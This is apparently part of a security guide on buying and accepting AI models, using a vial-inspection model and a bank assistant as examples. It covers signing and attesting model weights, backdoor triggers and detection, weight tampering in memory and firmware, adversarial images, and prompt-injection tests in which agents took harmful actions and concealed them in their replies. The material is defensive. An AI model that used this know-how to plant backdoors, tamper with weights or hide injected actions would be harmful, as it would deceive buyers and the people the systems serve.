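The manufacturer can require delivery in Safetensors or a similar format. If the supplier needs a public model that exists only as a pickle file, it should convert the file on an isolated computer that holds no passwords. Scanning the file first is worthwhile, but attackers can disguise malicious code to get past current scanners.

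### Hashes and signatures

Hashes can show whether the model's files have changed, just as they can for the training images. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash does not show who produced the file. An intruder who replaces the weights on the supplier's download server can calculate the new hash and publish that too. A digital signature guards against this with two linked keys. The supplier keeps the *private key* secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the list of hashes. Anyone with the matching *public key* can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list, but can't use the public key to sign a different list.

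The manufacturer must get the public key separately from the model. If both come in the same download, an intruder can replace the model, sign the replacement with a different private key and include the matching public key. The supplier could hand over its public key when the two firms sign the contract.

### The procedure for the vial system

SysArt, in a guide to running models on a company's own computers, recommends signing the weights together with the configuration and other files that the model needs. For the vial inspector, the work could go as follows:

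1. The supplier finishes its release tests and makes the tested files read-only. They include the weights, the inspection code and the default settings.
2. The supplier calculates a hash of each file and writes the file names, hashes and product version in a list.
3. A second employee compares the list with the test records and signs it. The private key stays in a device that can sign with it but never reveals it.
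4. The manufacturer's IT staff copy the delivery to an isolated computer. Before opening any model file, they check the signature, recalculate every hash and look for missing or extra files.
5. The manufacturer's quality unit approves the plant's own settings, such as the reject score, and signs a second list that covers them.
6. Every time the inspection program starts, it checks both lists. If anything differs, it does not load the model, and staff inspect the vials by an approved backup method.
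7. Once a day, a separate computer reads the files on the inspection server and repeats the check.
8. After each check, the computer that ran it records the time, the version and the result in a log that the server's administrators cannot edit.

The inspection program should read each file into memory once, calculate the hash from that copy and then use it. If the program checks the file on disk and then reads it again, an intruder could swap the file between the two reads.

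The daily check on a separate computer is needed because an intruder who controls the inspection program can remove the program's own check. An intruder with full control of the server could even send the separate computer the original files while running different ones. During planned maintenance, IT staff can rule this out by removing the server's disk and reading it on another machine.

A good log also limits how much a manufacturer has to re-inspect after an incident. Suppose the 6 a.m. check passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday. If the manufacturer can rule out earlier tampering that the checks missed, it has to re-inspect about 100,000 vials. With monthly checks, it might have to re-inspect three million.

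The signature on an old version remains valid, so an intruder could reinstall a genuine release with a weakness that the supplier has since fixed. The manufacturer must therefore compare the installed version with the one it approved. If someone steals the private key, the supplier must tell its customers immediately, give them a new public key and sign the current release again.

The procedure is most likely to fail when a check stops the production line and a supervisor wants to restart it. The cause may be harmless, such as an update that a supplier's engineer made without telling anyone. But if an intruder altered the model, staff who reinstall the software and carry on may destroy the evidence and leave the intruder's account open. The firms should decide in advance who investigates a mismatch and who may restart the line.

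### A standard for signing and a record of training

The supplier can use an existing format for the signed list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. The signing program lists the hashes of all the files, signs the list, and saves it as a separate file beside the model. Any customer with compatible software can then check the signed list.

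The specification lets the supplier sign with its own key, a company certificate or the free service Sigstore. Sigstore confirms the signer's identity, issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. The supplier can watch the log for signatures it did not make. Competitors can watch it too and may learn of a new release, so some suppliers will prefer their own key.

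Signing models is easier to introduce than checking the signatures. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in March 2025, but a signature only helps customers who check it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that tools for ordinary software packages can pin each package to an exact hash and warn developers about known flaws. Equivalent tools for models either don't exist or are immature. Hugging Face advises developers to specify an exact version of a model, but does not require it.

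A signature also does not show how the supplier made the files. For that, the supplier can keep a build record. SLSA, another OpenSSF specification, describes such records for software in general. For the vial model, the record would contain:

- the hash of the approved training images;
- the version of the training code and its settings;
- the name and hash of any model that the supplier started from;
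- the computer that did the training, and the date;
- the hash of the finished weights.

The training system should create and sign this record automatically, so an employee can't write a false one by hand. The manufacturer can then compare the first hash with the one it received after the review of changed labels. If they match, the record links the reviewed images to the installed weights.

The link is only as trustworthy as the training system. An intruder who controls that system could train on other images and record the approved hash, and Zingg and colleagues found that nobody can confirm such a record by repeating the training. The record still helps against mistakes and against anyone with less access, such as an employee who can replace finished weights but can't change the training system.

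### The AI bill of materials

A signed list covers the files in one delivery. An *AI bill of materials* lists everything the system is made from, including models, datasets, software and outside services. If someone finds a backdoor in a public image model, the manufacturer can search its bills of materials for products based on that model.

The two main formats began as lists of software components and later added AI. CycloneDX has had entries for machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX has had them, along with entries for datasets, since 2024. Either is suitable, and the supplier's and buyer's existing tools should decide the choice. In CycloneDX, part of an invented entry for the vial model could look like this, with the hash shortened:

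```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "vial-inspector-weights",
  "version": "4.2",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Vision Ltd" },
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e71a" }
  ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "public-image-model",
        "version": "1.0" }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
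      "datasets": [ { "ref": "vial-images-2026-09" } ]
    }
  }
}
```

The hash lets the manufacturer match the entry to the installed file. "Ancestors" names the public model that the supplier adapted, and "datasets" refers to another entry that describes the training images.

Knowing a model's ancestors is especially useful because weaknesses can pass from a model to those adapted from it. Nguyen and colleagues followed a flagged text classifier that other developers had adapted into 24 new models. Only four of the 24 had switched to Safetensors, and the other 20 kept the older file type. A buyer of one of those 20 would probably not recognise the problem from the product's name.

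Nguyen and colleagues say that the use of AI bills of materials to record security information and the origin of models is still at an early stage. They propose linking these bills of materials to machine-readable records of flawed models, so that a warning about one model automatically reaches users of models derived from it. A supplier could read the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to list software components as covering only code, so the manufacturer should ask for the weights and datasets by name in the contract.

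A bill of materials is also only the supplier's account. The supplier may leave out a component by mistake, or not know what its sub-supplier used. The bank's list might name the language model and its host but leave the entry for training data blank. That is still better than no list, because the bank can see what information is missing.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows only that the files match those the supplier signed, so a model poisoned or swapped before signing will still pass the signature check.

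Identical model files can behave differently on different computers. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm CertiK. CertiK's researchers loaded the same weights of a Qwen language model on a MacBook and on a server with an NVIDIA chip, then typed "hello Mr Andersen" on both. The model returned a polite greeting on the server, but on the MacBook it made an AI agent open the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for a hostile program.

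The difference arose because the two computers handle extremely small numbers differently. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, the server gave the correct answer, 2⁻¹²⁹, but the MacBook rounded the result to zero. This normally has little effect, but CertiK trained the model so that a hidden behaviour depended on one tiny value, which became zero on the MacBook but not on the server.

CertiK planted the behaviour itself, and The Hacker News reports no real attack of this kind. But the demonstration exposes a weakness in a common way of testing. If the vial supplier tests the model on a large server and the plant runs it on a small industrial computer, the results may differ even if the hash matches. The manufacturer should test the model on the hardware and software it will use in production, and record both alongside the hash. Differences between computers also affect the draft GMP rule that critical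 models must be deterministic, because a model may always give the same score on one computer but a slightly different score on another.

### Changes in memory and firmware

SysArt calls signing and verification "the single most effective control against model tampering". That may be right for files, but several teams have changed models after a file check would have passed. The following cases are all demonstrations, with no reported victims.

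In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a hostile Python module to rewrite a language model's weights in the memory of a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large models. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which makes a small change to one of the model's tables of weights. This can alter the model's answers on a chosen subject while the file on disk stays the same. They work for Stealthium, which sells a tool to detect such changes, but they reasonably point out that security software for ordinary processors can miss activity on a GPU. The attack needs hostile code on the machine, so signing and limiting the code that runs beside the model is a good first defence.

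Attackers may also alter a model through the software that runs it. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw to reach Ollama, a program for running models locally, and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw with an ordinary patch, which was enough because the flaw was in the code rather than the weights.

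*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping a particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. An attacker could stop the vial line this way, but would struggle to make the model pass cracked vials while otherwise working normally, because staff would quickly notice a model that got almost everything wrong. Memory that corrects single-bit errors makes the attack harder.

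#### Eclypsium's demonstration

The most detailed work on hardware comes from Eclypsium, which sells security tools for firmware and hardware. In October 2026 it published a demonstration carried out with NVIDIA (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026). The report's main point is that a component with enough access can change the weights, standing instructions or other data in memory after the usual checks. Eclypsium calls this problem an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots*, 2026).

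In one test, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such an attack can take less than a minute and that the user sees no sign of it. The researchers' report also warns about subtler changes, and Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, cites its example of a model that starts to write code with a particular security flaw.

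The attacker first needs a lot of access. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker must control one of two chips, and certain protections must be off. The first chip is the management controller, which lets staff restart and repair a server remotely. The second is the data processing unit (DPU), which handles network traffic and can read and change the server's memory if the protections allow it.

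An attacker can take over a DPU, at least in a laboratory. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated a way around the check that should stop an NVIDIA DPU from starting with altered firmware, then used the DPU to attack the memory of the server it was supposed to protect.

According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. These views are compatible because the attack works on a badly configured server. A customer usually can't see how a host has configured its servers.

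The risk is probably greater for the bank than for the vial manufacturer. DPUs are common in AI data centres, while a computer on a production line may not have one, and an intruder with that much access at the plant could simply change the reject score. The manufacturer should still put any management controller on a separate network, change its default password, install firmware updates and confirm that memory protection is on. The bank has to ask its host, through the supplier, for evidence that the host does the same.

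### When another firm hosts the model

The bank can't hash the model's files because it doesn't have them, and the version name in the supplier's log is only what the host reported. The bank can ask for an audit report that covers how the host signs its models, checks them at loading and protects its firmware. It can also compare the assistant's answers over time, although this may miss a backdoor that is rarely triggered.

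Stronger evidence is possible if the host uses secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the server's administrators are not supposed to read or change. They can also produce a signed statement, called an *attestation*, about what is running there. In the bank's case, it would work like this:

1. The bank's program creates a new random number, and the supplier passes it to the host.
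2. As the protected area starts, the processor calculates hashes of the software in it. That software then calculates a hash of the model's weights before loading them.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that belongs to that chip.
4. The host returns the statement through the supplier. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and checks that the random number is the one it sent. This prevents the host from reusing an old statement.
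5. The bank compares the hashes with those it approved. If they match, the assistant may send customers' messages to the protected area.

The host can give the bank a hash of the model's weights without revealing the weights. The bank can then check that today's hash matches last month's, even if it does not know what is in the model. An unannounced replacement, the case where the bank's position is otherwise weakest, would produce a different hash. If the host uses a public model, the bank can also compare the hash with the one the model's maker published.

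A statement may cover only the processor's firmware and the software that started, and not the weights. The bank should ask which files the statement covers and who has examined the software that calculates the weights' hash. A large host runs a model on many machines, so a statement from one is little evidence about the others. The supplier's software therefore has to check the particular machine that will receive the messages, and encrypt them so that only that machine's protected area can decrypt them.

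Even a complete statement describes the system only at one moment. Secure hardware encrypts the protected memory, which should make an attack like Eclypsium's much harder, but a flaw in the protected software could still let someone change the weights later. The bank also has to trust the chip. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which they connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted a key that Intel processors use for these statements. Someone with such a key can sign false statements. The attack needs physical access to the server, so it mainly matters if the bank distrusts the host's staff or the data centre.

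If the host offers no attestation, the supplier could run an open-weight model (one with downloadable weights) on computers it controls. It could then check the files as the vial manufacturer does and give the bank the log. The supplier would also have to protect the servers itself, which a small supplier may do less well than a large cloud company. This is probably not worth the trouble for an assistant that only explains opening hours. If the assistant can start payments, the bank should either get evidence that the weights have not been altered or have ordinary code and a person control every payment.

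## Testing against attack before the system is accepted

A valid signature shows that the buyer has the model its supplier released, but that model may contain a backdoor. The acceptance test is the last chance to find out safely before the buyer decides whether to put the system into use. Ordinary acceptance tests measure performance on typical inputs, but an attacker looks for an unusual input that makes the model fail. The buyer therefore needs separate tests for backdoors, hostile inputs and leaks. These tests can't prove that a system is safe, so the buyer also has to limit the harm from attacks the tests miss.

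### Why good test scores can mislead

Suppose the vial model has a backdoor whose trigger is a small blue dot, and a similar mark appears by chance on one vial in a million. A test set of 10,000 images would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one such mark (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000). The manufacturer would need about three million images for a 95% chance.

Even these figures overstate the chance of seeing the backdoor work in testing. The backdoor makes the model pass defective vials, so a dot on a good vial doesn't change the result. If 1,000 of the 10,000 test vials are defective, the chance is about 0.1%, whereas an attacker can put the dot on any vial.

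Test scores are also weaker evidence about ordinary failures than they seem. If a model catches every defective vial in a test of *n*, the highest plausible miss rate (the 95% upper bound) is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. A model that catches all 100 cracked vials in a test could still miss up to 3% of cracked vials on the line. Catching all 300 in a larger test would reduce that to 1%. The calculation assumes that the test vials are a random sample of those the line will produce, so it doesn't apply to vials that an attacker has prepared.

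### Independent test data and the features behind a decision

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 sets strict rules for test data, and these rules also help against some attacks. Nobody may use the test data to develop or train the model. If the test images come from the same pool as the training images, the developers must never have had access to the test images. The firm must log who opens or changes the test data, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how often the data is used. The final test should normally also use different physical vials from those in the training images. If a firm is too small to separate its staff, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training, but only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen it.

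These rules help keep false labels in the training images from spoiling the test as well. The record of use matters because a supplier that adjusts its model after each of 20 attempts at the same test is in effect training the model on that test.

The rules protect much less against a trigger. The draft requires test data to represent the intended use, including its rare variations, but a blue dot added by an attacker is not part of that use. The draft also discourages using generative AI to create test data. The manufacturer should therefore keep artificially altered images in a separate security test, with its own written justification, so that they don't distort the performance figures.

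During testing, the system should also record which features of the input contributed to each decision. For images, this can be a heat map that colours the areas that most affected the score. Someone has to review these features before the manufacturer approves the test results. A heat map might show that the model rejects vials because of a number printed on the tray, if most of the defective training vials came from that tray. An attacker who noticed this could get cracked vials passed by moving them to another tray, without tampering with the model.

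A planted backdoor is harder to detect with heat maps because, when the trigger is absent, the heat map of a cracked vial will probably correctly highlight the crack. The draft uses a rejection as its example of a decision to explain, but an attacker would want the model to *pass* bad vials. The manufacturer should therefore review the heat map of every defective vial the model passed, and of a sample of the good vials it passed.

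### Searching for backdoors

A tester with access to the weights can search for a trigger using a method called trigger inversion. For the vial model, a program looks for the smallest change that makes the model pass many different defective vials. The change usually has to be large if the model is clean, because it must hide or outweigh each defect, but a small dot may be enough if the model has a backdoor.

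TrojAI, a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, had teams compete to detect backdoors in models they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as AUC scores. The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the five image-classification rounds for which the report lists trigger-inversion results, the best score ranged from 0.86 to 0.93.

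Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same, so it might miss a slight tint over the whole image. It also needs a lot of computing and can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same result. It is still the most promising way to search the vial inspector for triggers, because the model is fairly small and an independent tester could examine it on the supplier's premises.

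Another approach looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. This is faster, but TrojAI found that it worked best on small models when comparable models were available for reference. It can also mistake a change in training for an attack. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a weight-based detector flagged two of six clean language models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how much the weights change at each step. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms. According to *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), a similar method for adapters, small add-on files that modify a model, needs labelled examples for each new model family and assumes the attacker isn't trying to evade it.

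#### Language models

TrojAI's best detectors for language models had perfect scores in the official test. The evaluators then tried the best detector from each of the top four teams on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. An earlier round with smaller language models had shown only a slight drop in such a test, so unreliable backdoors don't always defeat detectors. They are still a threat, because an attacker who can send the bank's assistant a hundred messages doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

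Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. It first prompts the model with special markers from its chat format, which can make a backdoored model repeat pieces of the text used to poison it. The scanner then picks out suspicious phrases, checks whether they draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable, and ranks the likely triggers.

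*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The poisoned models had backdoors with a fixed output, the kind the scanner is best suited to detect. The result on clean models is encouraging, but with only 13 tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

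False alarms matter because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 clean ones and probably the backdoored one. Most alarms would therefore be false, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

Some scanners can't confirm that a model is clean. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested one that correctly labelled four of five backdoored models. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

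Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the subject of a trigger rather than its exact wording. They train a public model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then compare the two on 518 groups of other prompts. The models tend to differ most on prompts close to the trigger's subject. For a model that reacted to obsessive Harry Potter fans, related prompts ranked near the top. The method might work less well with a buyer's own prompts, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain some. They also found only weak signs that one of their own backdoored models had memorised its poisoned training data, which suggests that Microsoft's scanner could miss that model's backdoor.

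#### What the bank can do without the weights

Most of these methods need the model's files, so the bank has to ask the model's host, through the supplier, what scans the host ran and on which version. TrojAI's report describes one exception, BAIT, which searches for an attacker's fixed output using the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The researchers included three closed OpenAI models in their test. The bank's supplier could try BAIT only if the host reveals those probabilities.

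The bank can also look for a backdoor by checking every request the assistant makes for a file or tool during ordinary tests. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied agents with a backdoor that makes them leak stored information. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, and scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%. But ordinary messages also set off triggers of two or three words by accident 0.1% to 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a test with 5,000 ordinary messages would set off the backdoor about 5 to 15 times, and the bank would see the resulting requests. This check could still miss a backdoor with a rarer trigger.

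A trigger can lie outside the messages an assistant receives, for example in the system date. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent that behaved normally until the system date reached a chosen year, then leaked login details on at least 99.6% of the relevant requests. Standard tests of the model's behaviour did not detect this. The bank should repeat part of its test with the assistant's clock set to later years and check the tool requests again.

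### Altered images

Evasion works even on a model without a backdoor. The attacker makes many small changes to an image that all push the score in the same direction. Suppose an image has a million pixels, each with the same small influence on the score. Random camera noise pushes some pixels up and others down, so most of the effect cancels out. The total is typically about 1,000 times the effect of one pixel, because 1,000 is the square root of a million. An attacker who knows the weights can make all million changes add up, which moves the score about 1,000 times as far as noise of the same size. Real models are more complicated, but this is roughly why passing a test with random noise is weak evidence that a model resists evasion.

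TrojAI's researchers also found weaknesses that nobody had planted, which they call "natural Trojans". For example, a model that learns to associate cows with grass may give the wrong answer when the background changes, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. The vial model's reliance on the tray number would be a similar weakness.

Testing should reflect what an attacker could know and reach. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft standard prEN 18282, has a clause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and others on testing for poisoning, altered inputs and leaks. Its table of contents is a useful starting point for a test plan.

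The supplier has the model's weights, so it should calculate the most harmful small changes to an image and report how large they must be before the model passes a cracked vial. The manufacturer should test attacks that could happen at the plant. Its staff can put marks, smears and scraps of label on cracked vials, change the lighting and run the vials through the line. They should also connect a laptop to the camera network and try to send the model old pictures of good vials. If that works, an attacker doesn't need to understand the model, and the manufacturer should secure the connection before addressing subtle changes to pixels.

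A hospital should take altered images more seriously, because scans can arrive from other hospitals or on discs that patients bring. It can test the scan reader on altered copies of old scans whose correct diagnosis is known.

### Hostile instructions

The best recent evidence on prompt injection comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the UK and US government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

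Every model failed some of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may resist better. When the researchers tried a collection of successful attacks on more models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

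The attackers knew more than someone writing to the bank would, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But each attacker had only one turn, while a bank customer can read the assistant's reply and try again.

Reading the replies is a poor way to test the assistant. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also met the conditions for hiding the attack about 53% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was about 24%. The bank needs a log of what the assistant did as well as what it told the customer. A test could go as follows:

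1. The supplier sets up a copy of the assistant with invented customers.
2. The bank lists the actions it most wants to prevent, such as opening another customer's file or changing the account that receives a payment.
3. Testers hide instructions wherever outside text can enter, including messages, uploaded letters and old documents in a customer's file.
4. A program searches the log for the forbidden actions, and people read the replies.
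5. After each failure the testers change their approach. They also repeat promising attacks, because the same text may work on one try and not on the next.

If the testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail, the formula used for the vials gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the attack success rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failing. Even a model with a true attack success rate of 0.5%, the lowest in the competition, would have about a 22% chance of resisting all 300 attempts.

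The bound applies only to attempts of the same kind, and only if they are reasonably independent. Sending one message 300 times with a few words changed each time is closer to a single test. In the competition, one type of message, which pretended to be the control panel of a simulated world, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If none of the bank's 300 attempts used that idea, their failure would not show whether it works on the system being tested.

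The choice of attacks therefore matters more than the number. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models, while none of those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked against Opus. A supplier that tests only with a list of old public attacks may score well against attacks that no serious attacker would use. The bank should pay for skilled testers who can invent new attacks.

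### Leaks of data and of the model

A model can reveal training data in its answers, and its confidence scores can also reveal whether a record was used to train it. A hospital that gave patient scans to its supplier can test the confidence scores for this leak without access to the model's weights, if the system reports them. The hospital takes 100 scans that the supplier used for training and 100 similar ones that the hospital kept back, and runs them all through the model. A program then uses the confidence scores to classify each scan as used for training or kept back. Random guessing would normally get between 86 and 114 right, so 130 would suggest a leak. Both groups must come from the same machines and period, or the program may only be detecting a change of scanner.

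When the supplier trains a language model further, it can add a few invented records, each with a unique number, to the training examples and then try to make the model output those numbers. This test doesn't cover the text the model's maker originally trained it on, so the bank should ask the maker for its own test results.

The bank's greater risk is the customer files that the assistant can open. Testers can log in as one invented customer and try to obtain a secret number from another customer's file. They should also check whether the assistant will put private details into a web link or send them to an outside tool, since its reply might look harmless even when it is leaking data. The assistant's standing instructions may leak too, so they should contain no passwords or other secrets.

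An attacker can copy the model by sending it many inputs and training another model on the answers. The supplier or host should test whether it can detect this and limit the number of queries. A limit of one query per second still allows 86,400 a day, and someone with 100 accounts can send far more. Returning only "pass" or "reject" reveals less than an exact score and makes evasion harder. But draft Annex 22 requires the vial system to log the model's confidence during testing where applicable. The manufacturer can keep those scores in a protected log that the line's ordinary users can't read.

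At the plant, copying the weight files is probably easier than sending millions of images. The manufacturer should test whether an ordinary user's account, a backup or a service engineer's connection gives access to those files. The contract may also have to permit some of these tests, because the host could mistake a tester who sends thousands of hostile queries for an attacker.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

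Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injection isn't enough, and that designers should restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from the decisions that control them. The bank could apply this to its assistant as follows:

| Task | Limit in ordinary code | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Explain fees | Assistant can read only the approved price list | Nobody |
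| Give a balance | Code opens the file of the customer who logged in; the assistant can't choose another | Nobody |
| Change an address | Assistant fills in a form but can't submit it | Customer, in the bank's app |
| Pay a new account | Assistant has no access to the payment system and can only prepare a request | Customer, and a bank employee above a set amount |

Limits on permissions are the easiest to test, because ordinary code either blocks a request or doesn't. A supplier may want to give the assistant broad access to make adding features easier later. The bank should refuse the extra access until it has approved the features that need it.

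Separating data from instructions takes more work. One way is to give the customer's letter to a model that has no tools and can fill in only a few set fields, such as a date and one of 12 request types. Ordinary code then checks the fields and decides the next step. If the letter contains a hostile instruction, the worst result should be a wrong entry in a field, because the model that read the letter can't open files or send messages. The assistant becomes less flexible, since an employee has to handle any request that fits none of the 12 types, but for a bank the added safety is usually worthwhile.

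Human approval works only if the person sees what will actually happen. The approval screen should take the account number and amount from the payment request, not from the assistant's summary, which an attacker may have influenced. Employees who approve hundreds of correct requests may stop reading them. The bank can test for this by mixing in false requests. If an employee catches all 50 false requests in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 6%.

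Draft Annex 22 allows a manufacturer to test a model less if a person makes the decision, but the manufacturer must then train and monitor that person and keep records. In Pharmaceutical Online, Sachin Bhandari calls this the harder part, because most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently. Adding a human check to reduce testing may therefore save very little time.

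The vial inspector makes 100,000 decisions a day, too many for a person to approve each one. The draft suggests that a model could mark a vial as "undecided" when its confidence is very low, so that a person can examine it. This helps with unclear pictures, but a backdoored model may report complete confidence when it passes a cracked vial. A second check that doesn't use the same images, such as an electrical test for leaks, is better protection because the attacker would have to defeat both.

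Both buyers need a way to keep working without the model. Before acceptance, the bank should switch the assistant off for an hour to see whether its staff can handle the messages. The manufacturer should measure how many vials its inspectors can examine by hand. If they can examine only 20,000 a day, the line has to run at a fifth of its normal speed whenever the model is unavailable. Managers should know this before they have to decide whether to switch the model off.

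### Who runs the tests and how they share results

| Test | Supplier's part | Buyer's part | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance | Provide earlier results | Run the system on independent data | Inputs and outputs |
| Search for backdoors | Let an independent tester examine the model, or obtain the host's report | Help choose the tester; agree the scope | Usually the weights |
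| Altered inputs | Calculate harmful changes | Try real changes at the plant or hospital | Weights for the supplier; the working system for the buyer |
| Prompt injection | Test the model, instructions and code | Hire testers; keep their messages secret | A test copy and its full log |
| Training-data leaks | Try to extract invented records | Compare records it gave with records it kept | Outputs, preferably with confidence scores |
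| Model theft | Test query limits | Test access to files on its own computers | Accounts of the kind an attacker might have |

The supplier can describe its results without giving away the attacks. It should state which version and settings it tested, what the testers knew, how many attempts of each kind they made, how many succeeded and which weaknesses remain. A report of only "no critical findings" is nearly useless, because the buyer can't tell whether the testers made ten attempts or ten thousand.

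The organisers of the injection competition faced a similar problem. They gave each AI company the attacks on its own models, gave the two government institutes the full collection, and published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. The bank and its supplier can likewise give working attacks only to the people who will fix them.

The bank should keep its own attacks mostly secret from the supplier, like its other test messages. If the system fails, the bank can explain the type of attack and give one or two examples, then replace those examples with new ones for the next test.

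### When to refuse acceptance

The firms should agree on the conditions for acceptance before testing begins, since it is much harder to call a result unacceptable when launch is a week away. A person or team outside the project, such as the bank's head of security or the manufacturer's quality unit, should decide whether to accept the system.

A successful injection isn't always a reason to refuse the system. If one attempt in 300 makes the assistant answer in rhyme, the bank can probably accept the system, although the true success rate could be as high as about 1.6%. If one attempt opens another customer's file, the bank should refuse the system however low the success rate, because ordinary code should have made that impossible. After the supplier fixes the code, the testers should repeat the original attack and then try new ones.

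The vial manufacturer should reject a model that detects fewer defects than the process it replaces, since draft Annex 22 doesn't allow a decrease. It should also reject a model if the supplier tested a different version from the one it delivered, or won't explain a failed test. If a scanner raises an alarm, the manufacturer should wait to accept the model until an independent tester has investigated, even though such alarms are often false.

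If the tester confirms a backdoor, the supplier may offer to remove it with more training. TrojAI's researchers consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, some specialised methods reduce the risk, but none can certify that a model is clean. The manufacturer should insist on a new model trained on reviewed images. The bank can't ask for that, so it should switch to another language model.

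Much more often, the tests will find nothing serious but leave some doubt. The bank can then accept the assistant for fees and balances without giving it access to payments. A supplier that wants the assistant to do more can return with better evidence or a safer design.

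## Controlling updates and watching the system in use

Once the system is in use, the buyer has to keep it secure without losing the evidence that it works. These aims conflict because security patches need to be installed quickly, but the buyer has to assess any change first to keep the system in a *validated state*, in which records show that it is fit for its intended use. Most changes can wait for that assessment, and the two firms can prepare for the few that can't. Between changes, the buyer needs to test the system on cases with known answers, because an attack on the vial model could leave the daily totals looking normal for weeks.

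### Patching against validation

The number of flaws to patch has more than doubled in a year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

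By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a steady share that amounts to about 1,400 flaws in 2026. Google counts far fewer, with 141 exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. The two firms evidently use different definitions, but both counts are rising.

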